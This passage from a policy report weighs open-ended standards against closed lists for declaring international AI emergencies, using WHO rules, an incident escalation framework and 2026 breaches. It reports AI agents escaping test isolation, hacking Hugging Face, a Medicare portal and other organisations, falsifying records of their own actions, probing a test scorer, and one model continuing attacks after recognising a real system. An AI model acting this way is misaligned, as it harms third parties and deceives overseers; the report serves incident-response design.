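Advocates of an open-ended standard can also argue from deep uncertainty, the planners' term for situations in which experts cannot agree on how likely different futures are, or even on which futures to consider. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to national governments. The paper does not propose criteria for an international declaration and states that it does not specify triggers, so the argument for an open-ended standard has to be reconstructed from it.

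Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can emerge suddenly and failures are hard to foresee. Even the most likely scenario will probably not unfold as planned. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

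Official lists can also stay focused on the threats that worried people when they were written. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that American officials used in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the government should be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues note that those scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. Britain's security risk assessment filters out novel dangers more directly, by excluding emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a minimum likelihood. Negotiators writing AI triggers in 2026 could make the same mistakes, giving several entries to incidents in that year's news and none to the new kinds of danger that emerge later.

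Governments can also disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where such disagreement can block joint action. An open-ended standard would at least let a decision-maker act on all the evidence while evaluators argued over one test result. But governments could still disagree about whether an event is "severe".

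Their alternative is to ask which capabilities a government would need across many possible crises. A capability here is something a government can do, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power, not something an AI model can do. They collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios for variety, for instance in whether anyone intended the harm, rather than for likelihood. For each scenario, they asked whether each capability would help, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

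They then compared the capabilities under several decision rules. One favoured measures that would help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another counted only the most severe scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. Of the results, this one best supports an open-ended standard. If governments need to coordinate in almost any AI crisis, they can sensibly start before they know which kind they face. A declaration whose main effect is to start that coordination therefore does not need a precise list of causes.

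The result was different under one rule, which counted only measures that could decisively change the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share. Containment matters in fewer crises than mobilising institutions does, but it can be decisive in them. This suggests using a broad standard for calling governments together and narrower conditions for ordering anyone to restrict a model.

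The results are too limited to support strong conclusions. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. Mengesha and colleagues call the collection of assessments "underpowered" and treat its rankings as tentative. They also preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms. That was sensible for a pilot, but the library may therefore underrepresent the ambiguous events for which an open-ended standard would be most valuable.

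Some kinds of list can still work under deep uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues give some credit to AI companies' if-then commitments, which do not require anyone to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Lists work much less well when the uncertainty is about what will happen rather than when, and the case for an open-ended standard rests on that kind of uncertainty.

Much of the preparation for an emergency does not depend on its cause, although, as supporters of a closed list point out, companies and governments can prepare more easily for listed events. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian organisations developed a "cluster system" that assigns lead agencies to sectors such as shelter, health and telecommunications. According to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, each cluster keeps capacity and standard procedures ready. The agency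 responsible for shelter can prepare to house people without knowing whether a flood or an earthquake will destroy their homes. An AI emergency system could similarly decide in advance who restores communications, who contacts the model's developer and who speaks to the public.

### Borrowing the Emergency Committee

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses the health model to support much stronger powers. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report. Contributors included people from several large Chinese technology companies.

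The report recommends "emergency intervention and joint response mechanisms" for extreme risks that no country can manage alone, and cites the experience of WHO's Emergency Committee. The measures could include suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. Countries would start them together when they identified "potential catastrophic or strategic risks".

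This condition is very loose for such drastic steps. The report does not define those risks or set out criteria for declaring an emergency. "Strategic" is especially worrying, because a government could apply it to almost any advance by a rival's AI industry. The comparison with the Emergency Committee also fails here, because neither the committee's advice nor WHO's recommendations are binding. The health model therefore does not show that governments would accept a broad standard that could be used to freeze a company's money.

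The World Internet Conference makes a better argument for flexibility by pointing out that international negotiations usually take years, while AI systems can change within months or weeks. But it proposes to solve this by regularly reviewing and updating safety standards, which would also work for a closed list.

### Making "extraordinary" and "severe" usable

An objection to all these proposals is that words like "extraordinary" and "severe" give a decision-maker almost no guidance. Two honest officials could disagree about whether an event qualifies, and a dishonest one could justify either answer.

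Supporters can reply that the words need not stand alone. The notification instrument in the health regulations asks whether an event is "unusual or unexpected", then gives examples such as an unknown agent or an illness more severe than expected. The examples guide governments without excluding anything. An AI agreement could do the same with indicators. Suppose that hospitals in four countries lose access to patient records on the same morning. The decision-maker might have to consider:

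- whether the affected systems share a model or supplier;
- whether the failure is still spreading after operators have tried the usual fixes;
- how long the hospitals can safely work on paper;
- whether any of the governments has asked for help.

No single answer would be decisive, but an official who declared an emergency when the failure had stopped spreading and hospitals were coping would struggle to justify the decision.

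Truby's severity scale could help in a similar way. The World Internet Conference suggests the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, as a model for classifying AI risks. But early ratings on that scale can be too low. Japanese regulators first rated the Fukushima nuclear accident at 4 in March 2011, then at 5, and did not raise the rating to 7 until a month after the accident began. A rule requiring level 6 or above would have delayed an emergency declaration for weeks. A scale is safer as one of several indicators, with officials free to act on the rating they fear an event will reach.

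Publishing the reasons for each decision would narrow the standard further. If the decision-maker had to explain which indicators mattered and why, governments could compare the explanation with earlier ones and object to unequal treatment. The meaning of "severe" would become clearer as cases accumulated. This would take a long time because international emergencies should be rare, and the decision-maker would have almost no precedents to follow in the first few cases.

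Publishing the evidence would also be harder than in health. It might include a company's trade secrets, classified intelligence or a software flaw that attackers could exploit before anyone fixed it. A decision-maker could publish a summary and show the full evidence to a small group of reviewers, but other governments would then have to trust that group's judgement as well.

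## Combining a short list with a general clause

The health regulations, which supporters of an open-ended standard usually cite as their model, also contain lists. In 2005 states stopped using a list of diseases to limit what the regulations covered, but they put two new lists into Annex 2, which governments use to decide whether to notify WHO. They also added a general clause, so an event can qualify even if nobody has ever named it.

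### How Annex 2 works

The 2005 text of WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* sorts events into three groups:

- Governments must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio due to wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS.
- They must always assess events involving certain other diseases. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* names cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, West Nile fever, and diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue.
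- They must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause.

Assessment means answering four questions:

- Is the event doing serious harm to people's health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant danger that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

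A government must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the questions, as PAHO explains. If it answers "yes" to fewer than two, the outcome on WHO's flowchart is "not notified at this stage", and officials reassess when they learn more. Governments should assess urgent events within 48 hours, according to PAHO (2023).

Suppose nine children in one city die of kidney failure within two weeks, and their doctors suspect a cough syrup. Contaminated medicine is on neither list, so health officials use the four questions. Nine deaths are serious, and clusters of kidney failure in healthy children are unusual. Those two "yes" answers are enough to require the government to notify WHO, even though no laboratory has found a poison yet. If the manufacturer exports the syrup, the answers about international spread and trade restrictions are probably "yes" as well.

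If there had instead been 30 mild cases of cholera in the city, as there are every rainy season, officials would have had to ask the same four questions, because cholera is on the list of diseases they must always assess. Being on the list does not make the test any easier to meet, so they might well have answered "no" to all four.

The always-notify list is more powerful. The text justifies it by stating that a case of any of those four diseases "is unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact", so the drafters answered two of the four questions in advance. The list is a shortcut through the general test, and leaving a disease off it delays notification somewhat but does not rule it out. SARS is on the list because of the 2003 outbreak. Basing a list on past crises in this way is fairly harmless when a general clause can cover new ones.

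However, Annex 2 governs only notification, so states that copied it as a test for declaring AI emergencies would be using its lists for a much bigger decision than they are used for in health.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) developed the most detailed AI design of this kind in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The team came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, and The Future Society. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear safety. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and looked usable with the information available early. They dropped intent because officials rarely know in the first hours whether anyone meant to cause harm.

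An incident can be escalated, which means mobilising an international response; trigger an alert, which means sending other countries information or offering them support; or be discarded, which means taking no international action. The criteria could be adapted for declaring an emergency, but escalation is not quite a declaration, since the framework does not specify which body would decide or what legal effect the decision would have.

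An assessor goes through them in this order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor also records whether confidence in the answer is high, medium or low. If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays under consideration while investigators look for more.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, for example, but the framework proposes no exclusions.
3. Does the incident meet an immediate trigger? If so, escalate.
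4. Is it part of a broader pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does the incident's spread across borders require international coordination? If so, escalate.
7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences for other countries, even if it is no longer spreading? If so, escalate.
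8. Was it a near miss that could have reached Level 4 or 5, with a cause that could affect other developers' systems or other countries? If so, issue an alert. Otherwise, discard it.

Criterion 3 is the short list, with three entries: an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen the weights of a model that could significantly help wrongdoers, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained; or a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.

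None of these entries requires anyone to have been hurt. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, explain that there is little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see the whole path from cause to harm. A company might discover the theft of its model within a day and never learn what the thieves did with it. The full paper cites the always-notify diseases as the clearest precedent. But unlike smallpox, which a laboratory can test for, "expert-level" help is a matter of opinion, so even this short list contains some open-ended standards.

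The later criteria serve as a general clause, and they are easy to meet. Severe harm in one country is enough under criterion 5, even if no other country is at risk. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough under criterion 6, with no minimum severity. Read literally, criterion 6 would require an international response to a chatbot whose bad advice cost a few customers in France and Belgium some money. A PHEIC, by contrast, has to meet every condition in its definition. Anyone turning the framework into a test for declarations would have to require several criteria to be met together, or at least set a minimum level of harm for criterion 6.

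### Adding up small incidents

Criterion 4 deals with harms that look minor one at a time. Gomez and colleagues group incidents by three kinds of shared cause, each with its own time limit:

- a technical cause, such as the same model or training dataset, within about 30 days;
- a shared context, such as companion chatbots with similar users, within about 60 days;
- the same behaviour in different models, such as flattering users' false beliefs, within about 90 days.

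If a new incident matches an earlier one within the time limit, the assessor adds their harms and applies the severity scale to the total. European financial regulation has a similar rule with a six-month window.

A developer can find technical matches in its own records, but the other two kinds usually require data from several companies, which only a central body is likely to have. An attacker could also exploit the time limits by spacing out a campaign so that each incident comes just after the previous window has closed. The assessor would then never add the incidents up, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window when new evidence connects old incidents.

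### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, then changed some of the facts to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Pattern of harm across borders |
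| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern of harm across borders, including deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news and video | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
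| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Warning of a wider hazard |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

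None of the ten incidents met any of the three immediate triggers. All five escalations came from the general criteria, so a closed list of only those triggers would have produced none. The five amount to four separate escalations, because the disinformation network was also part of the Russian influence campaign. The results are evidence for adding a general clause, but they don't make the triggers useless, because the triggers are meant for rare events and the sample contained no confirmed example of one. When the team changed the ricin case so that AI had definitely helped produce the poison, the case met a trigger.

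Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the criteria. The framework excludes no domains, yet the team discarded the Israeli case, which they considered the most severe of the ten, under a military exclusion. They suggest adding a way to refer such cases to another body. They also discarded the ricin case because nobody knew whether AI was involved, although under criterion 1 assessors should keep investigating when confidence is low. They then raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status. Annex 2 already has a similar status, "not notified at this stage", which leaves the file open.

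The deepfake case shows a problem with the severity scale. In one passage, the paper credits criterion 5 with catching the case, but in another it rates the harm at only Level 3 and attributes the escalation to its spread across borders. Grok's users were producing about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. But the scale defines severe harm mostly by tangible outcomes and has no adjustment for child victims. The scale's designers had months and did not quite settle the level, so an official on a deadline will find it even harder.

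The test is also limited because Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves, with no independent answer to check each result against. They picked incidents partly to explore edge cases, so the proportion that escalated doesn't indicate how often real incidents would. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. For now, the test is better evidence of where the criteria are unclear than of how accurate they are.

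### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act and identified four design patterns that could leave serious incidents undetected.

Laws can define incidents poorly by requiring confirmed harm, as SB 53 does in its entry on stolen model weights, or by treating each incident separately, which hides harms that become serious only in total. They can also use terms that nobody can test quickly. Before officials could apply the AI Act's entry on fundamental rights, they would need to identify every relevant legal obligation, decide what would breach it and work out what a breach would look like in a company's data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for such terms before an incident happens.

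The remaining pattern is to assume that every harm is an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The models are available almost everywhere, so any harm they do to these users crosses borders every week. Criterion 6 would therefore require permanent escalation, and governments would soon stop paying attention. If assessors ignored the ongoing harm, they could miss a sudden deterioration.

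The proposed solution comes from banking, where regulators expect some fraud and act when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Before anyone could set a tolerance for AI, companies would have to define psychological harms in the same way, then monitor them continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Until then, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

The word "extraordinary" in the PHEIC definition offers a simpler, if rougher, solution. A harm that continues at the same rate every week is not extraordinary, while a doubling within a month might be. Gomez and colleagues rejected novelty as a separate criterion because it isn't sufficient on its own, but it could still be a useful *necessary* condition. If a declaration required an event to be both unusual and severe, a stable background harm would not keep it in force forever.

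### Alerts for near misses

An alert gives officials an option between mobilising governments and doing nothing. The Moltbook incident is a good example of when they might want one. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. Some of the AI agents whose accounts were exposed had permission to use financial instruments. The company secured the database within hours, so little harm occurred, but operators of similar platforms had good reason to check their own systems.

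Under criterion 6, an incident that is still spreading across borders can also lead to an alert if the harm is reversible and containing the incident requires no action abroad. That seems sensible, because other countries need to know about the incident but do not yet need to act together.

Other emergency systems have had mixed experiences with intermediate levels. WHO's member states rejected an "early action alert" below the PHEIC, as described in the first section. Humanitarian agencies had three levels of emergency until 2018, when they replaced them with a single decision on whether to "scale up". Officials can use an intermediate level to avoid deciding whether to declare an emergency. The risk seems worth taking for AI, since an alert requires very little of anyone and its information may prevent the next incident. But an alert should not be a compulsory step before a declaration,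 because that would delay the response to the fastest emergencies.

Officials would also need to hear about near misses, but at present they mostly won't, because neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a separate duty to report them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers near misses only as part of other reports, some of which may arrive up to 60 days after a company has resolved a serious incident.

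### The EU's named and unnamed risks

The code of practice combines a short list with a general clause. According to Gomez and colleagues, it names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must assess these four and look for others, using broad categories such as risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

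This list is broader than the three immediate triggers. It covers the Claude Code hacking campaign, as cyber offence, and the Russian influence campaign, as manipulation, although neither met a trigger. "Harmful manipulation" is adequate in the code, where it identifies a risk for companies to study, but it would be useless as a trigger for an international emergency because someone uses AI to manipulate people every day. A trigger based on manipulation would need to specify a scale, a target or a degree of success.

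The code's general part is also easier to accept than a general clause for declarations. A company that looks for an unnamed risk and finds nothing has lost some staff time. But if an international body wrongly declares an emergency over an unlisted event, governments may disrupt services and accuse a company or a country for no reason. The code is therefore a good precedent for a duty to search for unlisted risks, but a weak one for a power to declare emergencies over unlisted events.

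### Will anyone read the clause narrowly?

Suppose a treaty allowed declarations for the three immediate triggers "and any other AI event of similar gravity". Lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items, a principle known as *ejusdem generis*. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane. The statute listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, followed by "any other self-propelled vehicle". The court concluded that the law covered only vehicles that run on land, even though an aeroplane is arguably a self-propelled vehicle.

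Treaties have their own rules of interpretation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls for reading terms in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The listed items would be part of that context, so a government that opposed a declaration could still argue that all three triggers concern exceptionally dangerous models or weapons, and that a flood of deepfakes from an ordinary consumer product is a different kind of event. The phrase "similar gravity" would help the other side, because it compares the seriousness of events, not their type.

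Annex 2 leaves much less room for this dispute. Its general clause expressly includes events of unknown cause and "those involving other events or diseases than those listed". It also gives unlisted events a separate assessment path with four questions, rather than covering them in a few words at the end of a list. Drafters of an AI agreement who wanted a broad clause could copy both features.

Some governments would prefer a narrow general clause, for the same reasons that make a closed list attractive. They could state the limit explicitly, for example by covering "other events in which a developer loses control of a model". Either a narrow or a broad clause is reasonable. The worst option is to leave the scope vague so that everyone can sign, because governments would then have to argue during an emergency about what the clause means.

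### A higher bar for unlisted events?

Both existing designs make it harder for an unlisted event to qualify than for a listed one. In health, a case of smallpox qualifies automatically, while an unlisted event must get two "yes" answers on an assessment. This requirement adds little burden, because officials can give those answers before they know the cause.

The gap is wider in the AI framework. The three triggers apply before any harm has occurred, but criteria 5 to 7 all require harm that has already happened or is still spreading. An unlisted danger that has not yet caused harm can therefore receive at most an alert, and only if it counts as a near miss. Gomez and colleagues left out other hazards for now because assessors would have to estimate how likely the harm was. That caution is reasonable, but it makes the combined design work almost like a closed list for dangers caught early.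 Suppose researchers found that a popular coding model had put the same hidden flaw into hospital software in 30 countries. If the developer could still shut the model down and nobody had yet exploited the flaw, the framework would produce at most an alert, even though repairing the software would take a coordinated effort.

There is still a case for setting a higher bar for unlisted events. Governments will have debated each listed event and agreed to it by name, while under a general clause they have to trust someone's judgement about events they have never discussed. A higher bar protects the value of their agreement on the list and gives them a reason to keep it up to date.

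Demanding more evidence for unlisted events could delay a declaration when it would be most useful, because evidence about a new kind of event is usually thinnest at the start. It would be better to require the same gravity and likelihood of harm whether or not an event is on the list, and to limit what a declaration does when the event is unlisted. A declaration for a listed event could activate measures that states had agreed in advance, including restrictions on a model. For an unlisted event, it could oblige governments to share information and meet within a day to decide together on any restrictions.

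## Would a list miss the emergencies that matter?

A closed list can fail to catch a real emergency in three ways:

- The type of event is not on the list, as SARS was not on the old list of diseases.
- The type is on the list, but the event has not done as much harm as the list requires.
- The event qualifies, but the facts reach the decision-maker too late.

An open-ended standard deals better with types of emergency that a list leaves out, but it has much less of an advantage on the other two problems. A standard that requires "severe" harm also has a threshold, though a vague one, and no wording can help an official who has not heard about the event.

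Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how much each problem matters. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody at either company intended this.

### What happened in 2026

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into its systems during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

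OpenAI reported in its technical account of the incident that the agents took login credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. When it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Law enforcement had therefore known about the attack for at least four days before anyone could identify the attacker.

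The news led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found that three of its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

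One model stole credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The third compromised a company's web application and stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's account does not mention telling any government.

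The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face breach but came to light last. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

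### How four sets of criteria would classify the breaches

The table below applies two reporting laws and two proposals to these events, as if each text decided whether to declare an emergency. The verdicts are this report's own, not those of a regulator or the texts' drafters. They are based on what was public by early December 2026, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them. For the framework by Gomez and colleagues, "met" means that an assessor would escalate the incident, because an alert falls well short of a declaration.

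| Event | SB 53's categories | EU definition | Gomez framework | Truby's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | **Disputed.** No reported injuries, but agents evaded OpenAI's controls and falsified some records of their work | **Disputed.** Agents took private data, but a breach of EU rights law is unproven | **Disputed.** At least an alert; escalation depends on whether the harm crossed borders | **Not met.** The companies contained the attack |
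| Anthropic's three breaches | **Not met.** No reported injuries, and no sign that the models deceived Anthropic | **Disputed.** Depends on whose data the models reached, and where | **Disputed.** Depends on whether the affected systems were in more than one country | **Not met.** The known harm was within the capacity of a single country |
| Medicare portal | **Not met.** No reported injuries or deception of OpenAI | **Not met.** No known patient data, disruption or breach of EU law | **Not met.** Minor harm in one country; at most an alert | **Not met.** Australia could handle the breach alone |

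The hardest cell to fill in is Hugging Face under SB 53, because it is unclear whether the breach fits California's entry on deception. METR found that agents had done extensive research into faking the records of their own actions, and had succeeded at some points in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. California exempts tests designed to elicit this behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI would find it awkward to deny this, because its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

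The EU verdicts depend on facts that the companies have not published. It is fairly easy to show that an AI system malfunctioned, and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes Anthropic's breaches to a malfunction. It is much harder to show that the malfunction led to one of the effects in the EU definition. The definition's entry on fundamental rights might apply if the several hundred rows of data included personal details of people in Europe, but almost certainly not if they were a French business's stock records. Even if the entry applied, there might have been no duty to report, because the AI Act exempts most research and testing on models before they go on the market.

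Truby's standard is the only open-ended one in the table, and the only one that none of the breaches met. It requires an event that no country could handle alone, and none of these breaches came close to that. The PHEIC test, which requires only a *potential* need for coordination, would have been easier to meet. States that want an open-ended standard in order to catch more events should pay as much attention to how grave an event must be as to which types of event the standard covers.

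### Were these dangers already on the lists?

Lists from 2023 and 2024 already included the broad types of danger behind these breaches. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and mentioned "unintended issues of control". OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, from May 2024, discussed cyber offence and loss of control.

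Before anyone had identified the attacker, Hugging Face, the victim, wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting.

California's SB 53 came even closer to covering the Hugging Face breach. The breach arguably involved two of the behaviours in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, an autonomous cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control. It fell outside that definition because the law requires a risk of far greater harm than the breach posed.

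The early lists were less accurate about how the dangers would arise. The 2024 scientific report classified cyber offence as a malicious use of AI and loss of control as a malfunction, but the cyberattack on Hugging Face resulted from a malfunction. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A treaty entry for "malicious use of AI to attack computer systems" might therefore exclude the breach, while "a cyberattack by an AI system" would include it.

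The July 2026 attacks also came from an unexpected source, the testing of AI models. OpenAI's 2023 framework had relied on tests to reveal dangerous capabilities before a model's release. Anthropic acknowledged that a test containing only fictional scenarios may look low-risk, and said that companies need to change how they think about such tests. A list that covered only publicly available AI systems would exclude OpenAI's internal research model, which drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

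Listing "loss of control" would not settle whether the Hugging Face breach counts either, because people define the phrase very differently. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions from laws, research papers and expert statements. Several, including some from 2023 and 2024, imply that people have no clear way to regain control, but OpenAI did regain it. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, although it found one more copy to shut down on 29 July. However, a US Senate bill quoted in the paper also includes AI systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended, and the breach would easily meet that definition.

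Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that do some harm but are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. All the 2026 breaches look like deviations. Drafters who listed only bounded and strict loss of control would be excluding these breaches on purpose, which is a sensible choice for a list of emergencies.

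Anthropic would go further and dispute that its breaches belong mainly under loss of control. It described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, since it had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation. That is a fair description of how the breaches began, but it fits less well with the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and did not treat that as a reason to stop attacking it.

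The early lists should not get too much credit, because "cyber" covers almost any hacking incident and including it took little foresight. The breaches also resemble one another, and Anthropic found its own by looking for the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had just disclosed, so they are weak evidence of whether the lists left out other types of danger. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor OpenAI's four categories, for example, named psychological harm to chatbot users, which Gomez and colleagues later judged serious enough to escalate.

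### Facts that arrive too late

If the Medicare breach had been an emergency, the criteria for declaring one would hardly have mattered, because 92 days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI had the incident in its records for at least 38 of those days. The company took at least 29 days to send the email, almost twice as long as SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident.

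Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached could not have reported the break-ins because they had not noticed that an AI system had broken in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also look into why government systems had missed the breach. An international body that waited for the affected country to notify it would have waited until September at the earliest.

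A late report can also hide a pattern. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face about three weeks apart, both times while trying to complete a task. Under the Gomez framework, an assessor who connected the two breaches could add their harms together. The Australian breach would not be enough to escalate alone, but the two together would be, because there would be confirmed harm in both Australia and the United States. No outside assessor could have connected them in July, because OpenAI had not yet told anyone about the Australian breach.

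At Hugging Face, the delay had less to do with disclosure than with understanding. OpenAI had parts of the story long before the attack:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about agents' activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
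- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, having blocked the routes it knew about.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

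A duty to notify within 24 hours might not have solved this. If the 24 hours began when a company concluded that it had a serious incident, OpenAI could say it reached that conclusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If they began at the first sign of trouble, the deadline would have passed in May, when nobody at the company understood what the sign meant.

A list could help most here. States could require companies to report certain simple facts, such as "an AI agent has reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to prevent it". An engineer could have confirmed that in May without knowing how serious it was or what would happen next. Companies would report a lot of minor slips, and someone would have to read them all, but an earlier warning seems worth that work.

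Even a prompt report would have left out some of what a decision-maker wanted to know. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

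Some facts may remain in dispute even then. OpenAI attributed the attack largely to agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thought the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing answers. Hugging Face lost the same data either way. But if an entry on a list depended on what an AI system was trying to do, officials could spend weeks arguing about whether it applied. Entries based on what the system did would be much quicker to apply.

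### Did the list work by staying silent?

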